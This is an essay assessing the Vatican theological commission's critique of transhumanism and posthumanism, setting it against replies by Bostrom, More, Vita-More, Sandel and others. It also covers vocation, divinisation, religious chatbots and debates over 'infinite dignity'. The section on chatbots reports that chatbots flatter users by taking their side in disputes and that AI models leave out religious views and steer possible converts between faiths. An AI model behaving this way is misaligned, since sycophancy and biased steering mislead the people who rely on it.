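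Transhumanists have an answer to n. 41. By 2003, critics had already called uploading escapist, and Bostrom replied that an upload could have a simulated body with all the usual sensations, or rent a robot to move around in the physical world. More calls the human body a "marvelous yet flawed piece of engineering" and says transhumanists want to improve it. He believes a mind always needs some physical form, though not necessarily a biological one. The people who propose uploading aren't trying to think without any kind of body, though a critic can reasonably doubt that a simulated meal is as good as a real one.

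The commission seems to base its picture of posthumanism on the movement's earlier years. *Critical Posthumanism Now* (2025) distinguishes several phases, including one of debates about enhancing the body, one about digital technology and AI, and perhaps a current one about ecology and matter. Cyborgs, which are central to n. 15, belong mostly to the older debates. Haraway has since rejected the label "posthumanist" and prefers to write about compost.

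After n. 15, "Quo vadis, humanitas?" also largely drops its own distinction between transhumanism and posthumanism. In nn. 54-55, it presents both movements as "a crusade in favour of science" with an "unrestrained and uncritical" belief in human enhancement, but Ferrando's article attacks that belief. A reader who began with these paragraphs would think that Braidotti and Kurzweil wanted the same future.

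Because of this, the commission loses some possible allies. It defends a "situated anthropocentrism" (n. 19), Pope Francis's phrase for the view that human beings have a unique value but can't live or understand themselves without other creatures. Herbrechter would reject the unique value, but he also thinks that human beings have a special responsibility for the planet and mustn't "argue themselves out of the picture". The commission is closer to him than to Kurzweil on that responsibility.

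## Why does the document reject transhumanism and posthumanism?

The International Theological Commission considers the wish to surpass oneself part of human nature and rejects it only where it would replace or suppress the human being (n. 23). It argues that people should ask what makes a life "authentically human" before asking how to get beyond human limits (n. 56). Its case against transhumanism and posthumanism is mostly in nn. 57-63 and continues in Chapter III, in the discussion of the body and disability.

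Most of the document's arguments apply only to transhumanism, so the best replies come from transhumanists and from philosophers who defend human enhancement without joining the movement.

### Resentment of the body

The theologians first question the motive for reinventing human beings. In n. 57, they trace it to dissatisfaction with what human beings are, and ask whether "resentment" towards real life is a good place to start. They exempt the struggle against unjust conditions from this criticism, but worry about people who reject themselves, above all those who see the body as an obstacle. Their everyday example is the "cult of the body" (n. 47), in which people use surgery and drugs to pursue a perfect figure while disliking the tired, ageing body they have.

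*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) answers an earlier version of this argument by Leon Kass, an American bioethicist who wanted people to respect human nature as a special gift. Bostrom replies that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned. He argues that people are wise to refuse cancer, malaria and dementia, and that human nature is also the source of cheating, racism and genocide. On this view, someone can want to change much about human beings without resenting them, as a doctor can hate a disease and care about the patient. Max More says much the same in Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, where he denies that transhumanists find the body "disgusting or frightening". He once wrote a letter telling Mother Nature that people had decided to "amend the human constitution" and meant to make her proud.

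A bad motive wouldn't show that an improvement was bad. A vaccine works even if its inventor resented being mortal. The argument is stronger if "resentment" means a dissatisfaction that nothing could end. Max More says transhumanists seek "perpetual progress" towards a goal that always stays distant. Someone with that attitude to her own memory would find it inadequate however much she improved it.

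The American philosopher Michael Sandel makes this argument without theology. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he objects to the drive for mastery behind enhancement, which he thinks leaves people unable to appreciate talents and children as gifts. He argues that good parents are open to "the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May, and love the child they get. A couple who had ordered a musical child would find that harder if she hated music.

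But childhood leukaemia is also unbidden, and Sandel accepts medicine that heals. His argument therefore depends on distinguishing diseases from ordinary limits, and it isn't clear which of these ageing is. He also asks people to be grateful for a gift while leaving open whether anyone gave it. The commission can say that God gave it, but only readers who believe in God will find that an advantage.

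### Perfection and "superfluous" people

In n. 58, the commission accuses the movements of "individualistic and elitist perfectionism". It argues that treating people as acceptable only if they improve might make some people alive today seem "superfluous".

The designer and theorist Natasha Vita-More, a leading figure in transhumanism since its early years, rejects the word "perfection". In *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World*, Vita-More (2026) points out that the word implies a final state and a single best form, while transhumanists expect improvement to go on indefinitely. This corrects the vocabulary but doesn't address the concern that some people might seem superfluous, since endless improvement would eventually make everyone outdated.

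Bostrom has a better reply. He distinguishes dignity as moral status, which is every person's right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have in very different degrees. Enhancement might raise someone's excellence without changing anyone's moral status. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white peoples, and he sees no sign that this reduced the status of those who already had it. The Vatican's 2024 declaration *Dignitas infinita* draws a similar distinction between the dignity people have simply because they exist and the moral dignity they can lose by acting badly, so both sides agree that a cleverer person isn't worth more.

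The transhumanists and the theologians disagree about who has this basic status and why. Bostrom bases dignity on what we are and what we could become, and he suggests that the status of people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease should "perhaps be decided separately" as a borderline case. Vita-More ties dignity to "agency, virtue, and self-cultivation", which people with advanced dementia can no longer exercise. She is answering critics who base dignity on unaltered genes, and presumably doesn't want to exclude these people, but her account gives no reason to include them. The theologians hold that people with dementia clearly have this status. The passages from Bostrom and Vita-More support n. 58 better than anything the commission cites there.

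Bostrom's use of dignity as excellence has also drawn criticism. He later developed the idea using the work of the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, but The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that he passed over many places where Kolnai warned against the kind of posthuman world Bostrom imagines.

In n. 58, the commission relies on Hans Jonas, a German-born Jewish philosopher. In 1979, with nuclear weapons and environmental damage in mind, Jonas proposed that people should act only in ways "compatible with the permanence of an authentically human life on earth". The commission says that some "hyper-technological theories" challenge this principle, but it doesn't name any. Bostrom could accept much of the principle, since he puts preventing human extinction before every other aim. The dispute is over what counts as "authentically" human. Jonas thought it essential that there continue to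 be people who can take responsibility. Someone who lived to 150 could still do that, but the drugged and contented citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* could not. Bostrom dislikes that society for a similar reason, and points out that its rulers deliberately made most of its people less capable.

A note to the same paragraph cites Thomas Aquinas against the idea that God had to create the best possible world. According to the note, Aquinas held that God could not have made the world better with regard to grace, which leaves open whether it could be better in other respects, such as human eyesight.

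### Would enhancement divide humanity?

The theologians fear a split between a superior humanity, with tools that bring it close to immortality, and a "primitive" one doomed to die out (n. 59). They ask who would qualify for the first group and who would decide.

Bostrom thinks two species are unlikely. He expects a continuum in which people with many different modifications overlap with people who have none. He also doesn't think unequal abilities lead to violence where laws are strong, since the tallest nine tenths of a population could already gang up on the shortest tenth and don't. But height is a poor comparison, because being tall doesn't help anyone become taller, whereas greater intelligence could help a family earn the money for the next enhancement.

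The American philosopher Allen Buchanan, who defends enhancement in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), takes the danger more seriously. He argues that being a person in the moral sense is a threshold. Someone far above it has no more rights than someone just above it, so enhanced people would have no claim to a higher status, though they might still have more power. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), Buchanan and three colleagues pointed out that the way a society works together shuts out people who lack certain abilities, as an economy built on written contracts shuts out people who can't read. Without intending harm, enhanced people could reorganise work and politics in ways that nobody else could follow.

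Buchanan answers that useful enhancements should be spread quickly. Governments pay for schools and vaccination partly because everyone benefits when other people can read and don't spread measles, and they would have the same reason to subsidise a safe drug that improved memory. Julian Savulescu, an Australian philosopher, adds that talent and disease are already distributed without regard for fairness, and that inequality would shrink if the worst off received enhancements first.

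That is possible, but recent medicine gives reason to doubt it. Mobile phones reached poor countries within about twenty years because factories could make them more and more cheaply. Treatments that need surgeons or cells prepared for each patient don't get cheaper that way. A gene-editing therapy for sickle cell disease went on sale in the United States in 2023 for $2.2 million per patient, while most people with the disease live in Africa. The commission's worry about division applies even if no one becomes immortal, since American men in the richest 1 per cent already live about 15 years longer than those in the poorest 1 per cent.

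It also warns that enhancement would weaken solidarity, but doesn't explain how. Sandel does, using the example of insurance. Healthy people pay for the treatment of the sick partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If people could see their genetic future, or choose it, those with good prospects might leave the common scheme, and successful people might stop thinking of their talents as luck. Laws can't make people see their talents as luck, but they can protect the common scheme. Countries with public health systems make everyone contribute, and a 2008 American law bars health insurers from using genetic information.

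### Designed children

The theologians also claim that transhumanists have lost interest in births except as a way of planning "genetically perfect" offspring (n. 59). Bostrom defends parents' right to choose genetic enhancements that don't harm their children.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known secular argument against genetically enhancing children in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). A girl whose parents push her to play the violin can argue with them and eventually refuse, but she can't undo their choice of a gene meant to make her musical. Habermas thought that someone who knew that others had designed her might no longer feel that she was the author of her own life, or their equal. He accepted genetic intervention against grave disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree to it.

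Bostrom answers that the girl wouldn't have chosen her genes in any case, since chance would otherwise have determined them. He argues that better health and more self-control would open more possibilities for her than they closed. He also points out that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted that children born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would suffer psychologically when they learned how they were conceived. The comparison with IVF is only partial, because those parents wanted a child, whereas Habermas was worried about parents who want a particular kind of child. But Habermas's argument doesn't apply to adults who alter themselves.

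Jonas had a different worry about births, writing in 1979 that if people abolished death, they would have to abolish procreation too, and the world would lose the newcomers who see it for the first time. This argument is the strongest support for n. 59 on the family, but the theologians don't mention it. Bostrom partly concedes the problem when he writes that people who no longer aged might need to have children "later and less frequently".

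### Hostility to religion, or a rival religion

According to n. 60, the movements see religion as resigned and fatalistic, with dogmas that block research by declaring the present human condition sacred. This description of the movements is partly accurate. In his principles, More challenges the idea that people should leave human nature unchanged to conform to "God's will". Bostrom mentions but sets aside the possibility that posthumans might offend a supernatural being.

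Other transhumanists have tried to reconcile their movement with Christianity, though the commission doesn't acknowledge them. In *An Epistle on H+ to the Italian Catholics*, Hughes (2009) wrote to a Catholic gathering on life extension as secretary of the movement's main association. He acknowledged that most transhumanists are secular but argued, after five years of talks with theologians and believers, that many of their ideas are compatible with Christianity. There are Christian and Mormon transhumanist associations. National Catholic Register's *CNA Explains* mentions both and urges Catholics to talk to transhumanists who really want to improve people's lives. Christian transhumanists generally hold that God can work through technology, as most Christians believe he can through medicine. *On the Magnificence of Humanity* (2026), a Christian transhumanist's reflection on Leo XIV's encyclical,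 praises the pope for making readers ask what new technologies will do for "the least among us".

In a Commonweal essay, Kevin Gallagher makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the theologians underestimate how religious these ideologies are. Drawing on Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, he describes people in Silicon Valley who await superintelligence as believers await the end of time, and who discipline their daily habits like ascetics. A few fear "Roko's basilisk", the future AI of an internet thought experiment, which would punish people who failed to help create it.

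Vita-More denies that transhumanism is a religion, because it has no rites or doctrines to accept on faith and its claims are open to evidence. That describes her own philosophical version fairly well, but *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, an academic study, finds a kind of faith in the conviction that enhancement will do more good than harm. Calling a belief religious doesn't make it false, though, and would be an odd objection from a Catholic. Gallagher uses the comparison mainly to show that people sincerely hold these beliefs and act on them, backed by billions of dollars.

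He also observes that the commission doesn't refute the two movements in detail, and he sees little need for it to, since the primacy of the human person is so basic to Catholic theology that it "almost goes without saying". This explains the omission, but transhumanists don't share that theology, and readers won't learn from nn. 57-63 why Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of dignity fails or whether enhancement could be distributed fairly. The document reminds Gallagher of earlier popes who condemned liberalism and socialism as counterfeits of salvation. Catholics can learn from such a condemnation what to avoid, but it gives other people few arguments to assess.

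### The charge of Gnosticism

The commission calls the shared error of the two movements "neo-Gnosticism" (n. 61), a term from Pope Francis. The original Gnostics were religious groups of the first centuries after Christ. According to Jonas's classic study, many of them believed that an ignorant or hostile lesser god had made the world, and that a divine spark lay trapped in the human body and could be freed by secret knowledge. The commission uses the name by analogy for any attempt to save people by separating them from the body, the cosmos, the community and history.

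The analogy fits mind uploading but little else in transhumanism. Most transhumanists believe that only the material world exists, and Vita-More writes that many of them care more about extending healthy biological life than about abandoning it. They also base their hopes on published science rather than secret knowledge. The commission quotes a 2018 Vatican letter's criticism of "merely interior" salvation, but that description hardly fits gene therapy and artificial organs.

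In *A False Account of Transhumanism* (2024), the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon replies to a scientist who called transhumanism a death cult. He argues that the charge applies to such critics themselves, since they often hope for an immaterial heaven, while transhumanists want to go on living in a better world that is just as real as this one. This argument works against some believers but not against the commission, which teaches that the dead will rise with bodies (n. 153).

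The half of the Gnosticism charge about "community and history" is more plausible. Someone who expects technology to save him personally may feel that he owes little to the people around him or to those who died before the technology arrived. Indeed, More describes transhumanism in terms of each individual's freedom to change. But that isn't enough to make it Gnostic, since individualism is a common fault and most individualists aren't Gnostics.

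Posthumanists fit the description even less, since they insist that people belong to nature and history. The commission argues against them separately (n. 125), saying that even when people try to lower themselves to the level of animals, they are acting as human beings, because no other creature could try. A posthumanist can agree that only humans write philosophy, and that this is an unusual ability, but still question whether it gives them a higher rank. Similarly, a nobleman who argued against the privileges of nobles could be right, even though he was using an education that only nobles received.

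### Distraction from people who suffer now

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" calls transhumanist dreams "a sort of mass distraction" that diverts resources and energy from the daily struggles of suffering people (n. 63). Bostrom had answered this charge in a fairy tale more than twenty years earlier.

In Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (2002), a dragon demands human victims every evening, eventually 100,000 a day. Nobody can kill it, so people build a railway to deliver the victims and spend a seventh of the economy on managing the deaths. When scientists propose a missile, their petition gets lost because the king is away hunting tigers, one of which had eaten a farmer. His adviser on morality says that life's finitude is a blessing, in phrases that Bostrom took almost word for word from Kass. Then a small boy says he wants his granny back. The king finally pays for the missile, it kills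 the dragon, and he asks why they started so late.

The dragon in Bostrom's fable stands for ageing. He argues that people have grown so used to the largest cause of death that they no longer see it as a problem, while they treat smaller dangers as emergencies. If he is right, research on ageing isn't a distraction from suffering, and the theologians would be the ones ignoring it. Bostrom also sees no point in prolonging frailty, so his aim is close to the medical progress that the commission welcomes in n. 47. The poor would benefit too if they could get the treatment, since the World Health Organization expects four fifths of people over 60 to live in low- and middle-income countries by 2050.

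The fable is persuasive about priorities, but it makes the choice too easy. The dragon is an external threat, and killing it leaves everyone the same as before, only safer. Ageing, however, is part of how bodies work and of how one generation makes room for the next. A cure would also keep dictators in office. Bostrom leaves these difficulties to the "reorganization" that the king announces at the end.

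As for money, Altos Labs, a company that studies how to rejuvenate cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion. The world spent about $4 billion on fighting malaria in 2023, less than half of what the World Health Organization said was needed. The contrast is uncomfortable, but there is little reason to think that Altos's investors would otherwise have funded malaria control, and rich governments that cut their aid budgets aren't doing so to fund research into longer lives. The theologians may have a stronger case about attention, though they offer no evidence that people who read about living for ever care less about the poor.

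### Disability and dependence

The commission's most original argument, in n. 118, is that dependence and vulnerability belong to every human life, so disabled people show something true of everyone. It adds that God doesn't directly will congenital disabilities, but that in the context of a whole life a disability can be an occasion for "good, wisdom and beauty". The commission admits that this is "very delicate ground" and needs much more thought.

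The document draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that moral philosophers write as if healthy, independent adults were the normal case. Everyone starts life helpless, most people are helpless again at the end, and many are at times in between. A society that admires only independence will therefore misunderstand most of its members, including the independent ones, who needed years of care to become independent.

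Some disability scholars are also suspicious of transhumanism. Gregor Wolbring, a Canadian biochemist born without legs, argues that transhumanists judge everybody the way disabled people are often judged, as having defective bodies because they lack certain abilities. The American scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson wrote in 2012 that disability is worth conserving because it produces knowledge and relationships that a world designed to eliminate it would lose. Outsiders also tend to overestimate how unhappy disabled people are. When Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 Americans with moderate to serious disabilities in the 1990s, more than half described their quality of life as good or excellent.

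Tom Shakespeare, a British sociologist with restricted growth, agrees that society disables people, for instance by building stairs where it could build ramps, but he insists that their bodies can disable them too, as with chronic pain, which a ramp can't remove. He therefore doesn't see wanting treatment as a betrayal. Some conditions are also much worse to live with than others. A Deaf woman who considers herself part of a community with its own language may not want to hear, but a man with a fatal muscle-wasting disease usually wants a cure.

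The commission has trouble accounting for this variety because it calls disability "an inescapable element" of a disabled person's identity. That may be true of the Deaf woman, but it doesn't describe someone who broke his back last year and hopes to walk again. The paragraph praises the "voice of people with disabilities" without quoting any of them.

Transhumanists can also accept most of MacIntyre's argument, because people would still start life as babies and enhancements would create new kinds of dependence. For example, more than 350 blind people received retinal implants from the American company Second Sight, which stopped supporting the devices around 2020 and left some of these people with implants that nobody would repair.

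### A brain implant put to the test

In n. 55, the theologians define enhancement as the use of technology to raise abilities "beyond what is considered normal or average", and ask how far people may go while keeping the good of the human being as the ultimate goal. They say improvement must balance what is technically possible against what is "humanly sensible".

A brain implant already allows Casey Harrell, an American in his forties, to speak through a computer. He had lost intelligible speech to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023, surgeons at the University of California, Davis, placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that directs speech. A computer recognises the signals his brain sends when he tries to talk and speaks the words in a synthetic copy of his old voice. In results published in 2024, the system got about 97 per cent of words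 right at roughly 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

Harrell's implant is clearly acceptable by the document's standards. The commission welcomes medical progress, and it believes that people become themselves through their relationships with others (n. 119). The implant lets Harrell talk to his family again. It would still be acceptable if engineers made it five times faster, because they would only be restoring an ability he had before.

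If a later version let him compose text at 400 words a minute, he would be enhanced by the definition in n. 55, but it is hard to see what moral line he would cross in going from 160 words a minute to 161. Being above normal can't be wrong in itself, since the theologians praise prevention campaigns, and vaccinated people have a resistance to disease that nobody is born with.

The test is more useful when applied to what someone does with the device. If the software reminded Harrell of a guest's name, it would help him to be with other people. If his wife asked whether he forgave her and the software supplied a graceful answer before he had thought about it, he would speak more fluently but lose the reason for speaking. The same electrodes could do both, so a rule about hardware or speed would not distinguish the two uses. The phrase about the good of the human being distinguishes them reasonably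 well.

Catholic medical ethics would probably rule out the implant today for a healthy lawyer who wanted it to get ahead. Brain surgery carries a risk of bleeding and infection, and the tradition has long held that surgeons may injure a healthy body only for the good of the whole person. If the procedure became as safe as laser eye surgery, this objection would mostly disappear, and the commission would have to rely on its social argument. Once a few lawyers had the implant, firms might expect it of the rest. Vita-More would object to that too, because she defends "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's body or to refuse. But a right to refuse doesn't help much if a lawyer would lose her career by refusing. The theologians are right that enhancement can't be only a private choice, though they don't say whether they would ban the implant, subsidise it or forbid employers to ask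 about it.

The theologians are firmer on other points. People must accept their bodies as male or female (n. 117), and a note quotes *Dignitas infinita* against sex-change operations, except to treat genital abnormalities. Only God may decide who is born and who dies (n. 122). A higher-ranking text, the doctrinal office's 2008 instruction *Dignitas personae*, had already rejected genetic engineering for purposes other than treatment. Some of the theologians' categories are less careful. For example, they list artificial fertilisation as a form of enhancement (n. 55), although it gives infertile couples an ability that most people have. The Church opposes IVF for other reasons.

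Most enhancements that adults might choose for themselves, including drugs for memory and concentration, fall between these lines. The hardest case may be the one Bostrom cares about most, a drug that kept people healthy until 110. It would work by preventing cancers, strokes and dementia, which doctors already try to prevent. Each effect would count as medicine, but together they would extend people's lives far beyond the average. Nothing in n. 55 settles whether the theologians should welcome such a drug.

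## What account of the human being does the document offer instead?

The International Theological Commission spends most of "Quo vadis, humanitas?" on what a human life is for, a question that even someone who stayed healthy until 110 would still face. The Commission believes that God calls each person into existence out of love, that every human life is a reply to that call, and that people become themselves through the way they answer.

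### Life as a vocation

Catholics often use the word "vocation" for the decision to become a priest or a nun. The theologians apply it to everyone, so a woman too ill to work has a vocation as much as a surgeon does. They follow Pope Francis, who said in 2024 that the human being "is himself or herself a vocation" (n. 99). In *Where is humanity going?*, the American cardinal Cupich (2026) explains that a vocation in this sense is "not merely about a career choice" but about a person's whole approach to God and other people.

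The commission reasons that if God wanted each person, nobody exists by mere chance (n. 100) and nobody is "superfluous" (n. 101). This answers its fear that a society devoted to enhancement would find some people unnecessary.

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" criticizes a "culture of non-vocation", in which young people plan for a profession and a secure income but have no sense that anyone is asking anything of them (n. 103). It adds that people who try to design their lives entirely by themselves paradoxically tend to conform. This observation is shrewd, because a teenager who rejects every inherited purpose still has to get her goals from somewhere, and she will probably get them from whatever her friends admire.

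But people can mistake pressure from a parent or a priest for a call from God. The theologians recommend prayer (n. 102) and the example of Mary, who spent years thinking over what had happened to her (n. 105). They don't explain how to tell a real call from an imagined one.

### A gift and a task

The chapter on identity describes the self as something people receive and then have to work on (nn. 106-116). Nobody chooses their parents or first language, and these influence who a person becomes without determining it. People also marry, emigrate and learn new languages, and these choices change who they are (n. 113). The commission compares forming an identity to sewing a suit that fits instead of putting on a ready-made uniform (n. 116).

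The gift has to come first for psychological as well as religious reasons. People learn to value themselves because someone else valued them before they had achieved anything (n. 110). Those who weren't valued this way may look for recognition online, where they have to keep earning it (n. 43).

People also need the means to carry out the task. *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (n. 111) quotes the Vatican's 2024 declaration on dignity, *Dignitas infinita*, which holds that freedom depends on economic, legal and political conditions. A girl who leaves school at twelve to work in a brick kiln has received the same gift as anyone else, but has little chance to use it.

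### Guardini and the four tensions

The commission thinks people often fail at this task by oversimplifying what they are. It takes the idea from Romano Guardini, an Italian-born German priest and philosopher. In *Der Gegensatz* ("Opposition", 1925), Guardini distinguished opposites from contradictions. Good and evil contradict each other, so people must choose between them. Rule and spontaneity are opposites that need each other. To improvise, for example, a jazz pianist must know harmony but also do more than follow its rules. Jorge Bergoglio, the future Pope Francis, went to Germany in 1986 to write a doctoral thesis on Guardini. He never finished it, but he returned to the idea of opposites in tension throughout his writing as pope.

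The theologians adapted the document's four pairs from their 2004 study of the human person as the image of God, so the pairs are not Guardini's own.

| Tension | How people lose one side of it | What Christians hope for |
|---|---|---|
| Body and spirit | They regard a person as only matter or only mind (n. 134) | The dead will rise with bodies that express who they are (n. 153) |
| Man and woman | One sex dominates the other, or people deny the difference (n. 136) | Both have the same dignity, and the difference lasts even after the resurrection (n. 154) |
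| Individual and community | The group absorbs the person, or the person lives only for himself (nn. 120 and 155) | People belong to one another in the Church without losing themselves (n. 155) |
| Finite and infinite | They treat limited things as absolute, or escape from limits into fantasy (n. 13) | God loves people as limited beings and promises more than they can imagine (n. 152) |

The commission regards the last tension as the deepest. It draws on the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who described two kinds of despair in *The Sickness unto Death* (1849). In one, a person gets lost in possibilities and never becomes anyone in particular, and in the other, a person settles for being like everybody else. The commission sees transhumanism and posthumanism as new attempts to escape the same tension.

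Christians believe that Jesus was fully God and fully human, so the infinite and the finite met in one person without either cancelling the other. The theologians therefore say that all four tensions find their balance in him (n. 161). Readers who don't share that belief can still accept the description of the tensions, which is perceptive, but it helps less with decisions. A couple choosing between caring for a sick father at home and keeping their jobs already know that they are individuals who belong to a family, but they need to know how much weight to give each side.

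### Becoming more than human

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* treats the wish to surpass oneself as healthy (n. 23). Because people know that they are finite, they can't help thinking about what lies beyond their limits (n. 13). The document explains this restlessness with Augustine's words to God, "our hearts are restless until they rest in you" (n. 138). If God made people for himself, their dissatisfaction with everything else is a sign of that purpose. On this account, transhumanists are right that people long to surpass themselves, even if they look for satisfaction in the wrong place.

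An evolutionary biologist might explain the restlessness more simply by saying that ancestors who kept looking for better land and more food probably left more descendants. If so, nothing guarantees that the restlessness can ever be satisfied. The commission assumes without argument that it can.

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* takes its model for going beyond the human from Dante (n. 24). At the start of his *Paradiso*, Dante looks at Beatrice, his guide, feels himself change, and rises into heaven without climbing. He compares himself to Glaucus, a fisherman in Greek myth who ate a herb and became a sea god. He coins a verb for the change, *transumanar*, "to pass beyond the human", and admits that words can't convey what it means.

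The theologians also quote Dante's Ulysses, who urges his crew to sail on because they "were not made to live like brutes" (n. 138). They present his voyage as an image of the human longing to know everything. But Dante put Ulysses in Hell, and the voyage ends when a storm sinks the ship within sight of the mountain of Purgatory. Together, the two scenes illustrate the commission's argument. Both men want to go beyond human limits, but Ulysses relies on his own skill and drowns, while God lifts Dante up.

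Theologians call what happens to Dante divinisation. In the fourth century, Athanasius of Alexandria wrote that the Son of God became human "to make us God" (note 22). He didn't mean that people become additional gods. Early Christian writers compared the change to iron in a fire, which glows and burns but is still iron. According to the commission, people who share God's life in this way become more human (n. 147).

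"Quo vadis, humanitas?" calls this the "exact opposite" of transhumanist "self-deification" (n. 161). The two differ in who does the work and in what people receive. Divinisation is friendship with God, and friendship depends on another's love, which nobody can manufacture, even with technology good enough to improve human memory.

The teaching on divinisation gives no reason by itself to oppose medicine that extends life, since a man who lived to 150 could still become a friend of God. It only rules out the belief that a longer life would be salvation. A transhumanist can reply that a treatment for ageing could be tested, whereas the gift of divinisation arrives in full only after death, when the living can't check it.

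### The "virtual God" and religious chatbots

In nn. 48-50, the commission describes a false version of this gift. It welcomes what the internet has done for religious life, especially during the pandemic, but fears a "religious market" in which people pick what suits their feelings and belong to no community. In extreme cases, people ask for virtual blessings and exorcisms. The commission warns that technology may offer a "God in its own image and likeness", a "virtual God" in place of the living one.

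The German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach made the same accusation against all religion in 1841, when he argued that people created God by projecting their own best qualities onto an imagined being. The commission doesn't say why the charge should apply to software and not to the Church. Its best answer would probably be that the God of the Bible often tells believers what they don't want to hear, while a God whom users could adjust to their tastes would not.

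That is a danger with chatbots, because developers train them partly on users' ratings, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them. If a man gives a chatbot only his side of a quarrel with his brother, it may tell him that he was right, whereas a priest may tell him to apologise.

Axios' *Meet chatbot Jesus* (2025) describes apps that let people "text with Jesus", generate personal prayers or confess their sins. According to eNCA's *Virtual Jesus?*, one of them, Text With Jesus, has thousands of paying subscribers, who can also question Mary, Joseph and nearly all the apostles. In Catholic teaching only a priest can give absolution, so confessing to an app can bring comfort but is not the sacrament. Some developers have more modest aims. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* quotes a Christian chatbot's stated aim "to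 complement, not replace, pastoral care".

Many practising Christians in America trust AI on spiritual matters. Christianity Daily reports a November 2025 survey of 1,514 adults by Barna, a Christian polling firm, in which 30 per cent agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. The figure was 34 per cent among practising Christians and 27 per cent among non-Christians. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of practising Christians said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth.

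The same people are uneasy about AI. Barna found that 83 per cent of practising Christians worried that AI would misinterpret scripture, and its *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority* reports that 65 per cent worried about it becoming a substitute for God. Barna also found that fewer use AI than say they would trust it, with only about a third of practising Christians having asked it for spiritual guidance or help with the Bible in the previous month. A third wanted their own pastor's advice about AI, but just 12 per cent of pastors felt ready to give it.

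The commission expects people who trust technology to find human guides "superfluous" (n. 48). The best evidence on this is *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 695 Americans in two studies. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with a correlation of about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they also sought more advice from sources that were neither AI nor religious. That habit accounted for about four fifths of the link between religious practice and asking chatbots in the first study and about two thirds in the second.

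This suggests that religious people are adding chatbots to the advisers they already have. The surveys can't show whether they will ask their priest less often in five years. Zheng and colleagues also asked about moral advice rather than worship, though they found that religious people were somewhat more inclined to see chatbots as humanlike.

Believers seem to resist when a machine takes a religious office, so it doesn't look as if people are about to worship computers. In 2024 an AI "priest" on a Catholic website lost its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues studied robot preachers at a Buddhist and a Taoist temple and found in 2023 that people who heard a robot's sermon found the preacher less credible, and were less committed to their religion afterwards, than people who heard a human's.

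General-purpose chatbots may leave God out more than they replace him. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports three studies by a group of universities, which found that AI models tend to omit religious perspectives when people ask about subjects such as grief, guilt and marriage. The models also steer people who are thinking of converting towards some faiths and away from others. A widow who asks how to bear her loss may therefore get sound psychological advice and no mention of prayer, even if prayer would help her most. This danger is much less dramatic than the commission's "virtual God", but far more people use ordinary chatbots than apps that imitate Jesus.

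### Can human dignity be infinite?

The document's argument opens with the claim that every person has "infinite dignity" (n. 2). Some Catholics object that this is too generous. *Pope Leo endorses Francis' error of 'infinite dignity' in new Vatican document* (2026), from the conservative Catholic site LifeSiteNews, makes the traditionalist case that only God is infinite, so only God's dignity can be. It argues that human dignity rises and falls with a person's condition, because original sin wounded it, Christ's grace heals it, and anyone who commits a mortal sin forfeits its supernatural form. On this view, calling human dignity infinite suggests "a limitless human goodness" and pushes original sin aside.

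LifeSiteNews also objects to the consequences of this view. The Church long accepted the death penalty, and Thomas Aquinas defended it by arguing that a criminal falls from human dignity through his crime. That defence fails if nobody can lose any dignity, and in 2018 Pope Francis changed the Catechism to call executions inadmissible. The site fears that Catholics will also stop ranking moral evils, since every offence would violate the same absolute value.

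Defenders can reply that "infinite" here means unconditional. The Vatican bulletin that carried the 2024 declaration traces its approach to Francis's idea of a dignity "beyond all circumstances". John Paul II had already used the phrase in 1980, when he told disabled people in Germany that God's love gives each human being an infinite dignity. The commission does discuss original sin, in nn. 139-142. LifeSiteNews also accepts that every sinner keeps a basic dignity, so part of the dispute is over the word "infinite".

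Both sides could learn from a passage of Aquinas that the commission cites for another purpose (note 62). Aquinas writes that some created things have "a certain infinite dignity" because of their closeness to God, who is infinite. This counts against the claim that only God can have infinite dignity. But his examples are Christ's human nature, Mary, and the happiness of those who see God. To extend the phrase to everyone, the theologians have to rely on the belief that God loves every person and calls each one to share his life.

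The worry about ranking evils is weaker, because a slap and a murder can offend the same person's dignity while the murder does far more harm. The word "infinite" would mislead only someone who tried to calculate with it, for example by reasoning that if one life has infinite value, saving two is no better than saving one.

Leo XIV has since defended infinite dignity in *Magnifica humanitas* (n. 53). LifeSiteNews (2026) objected that this makes Christ and any human being "equivalent", whatever the person's religion or state of grace. That doesn't follow, because Christians believe Christ is God by nature, while the commission says people receive their dignity as a gift.

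### The sexed body

Other Catholics think the Church applies its own principle too narrowly. The commission calls accepting one's body as male or female one of today's greatest challenges, and asks people to see that body as a gift, not a prison (n. 117). It says that being a man or a woman is not something to manage "according to subjective perception", and that the tendency to deny the difference is dangerous (n. 136). This teaching comes largely from Francis, John Paul II and *Dignitas infinita*, which critics had already objected to in 2024.

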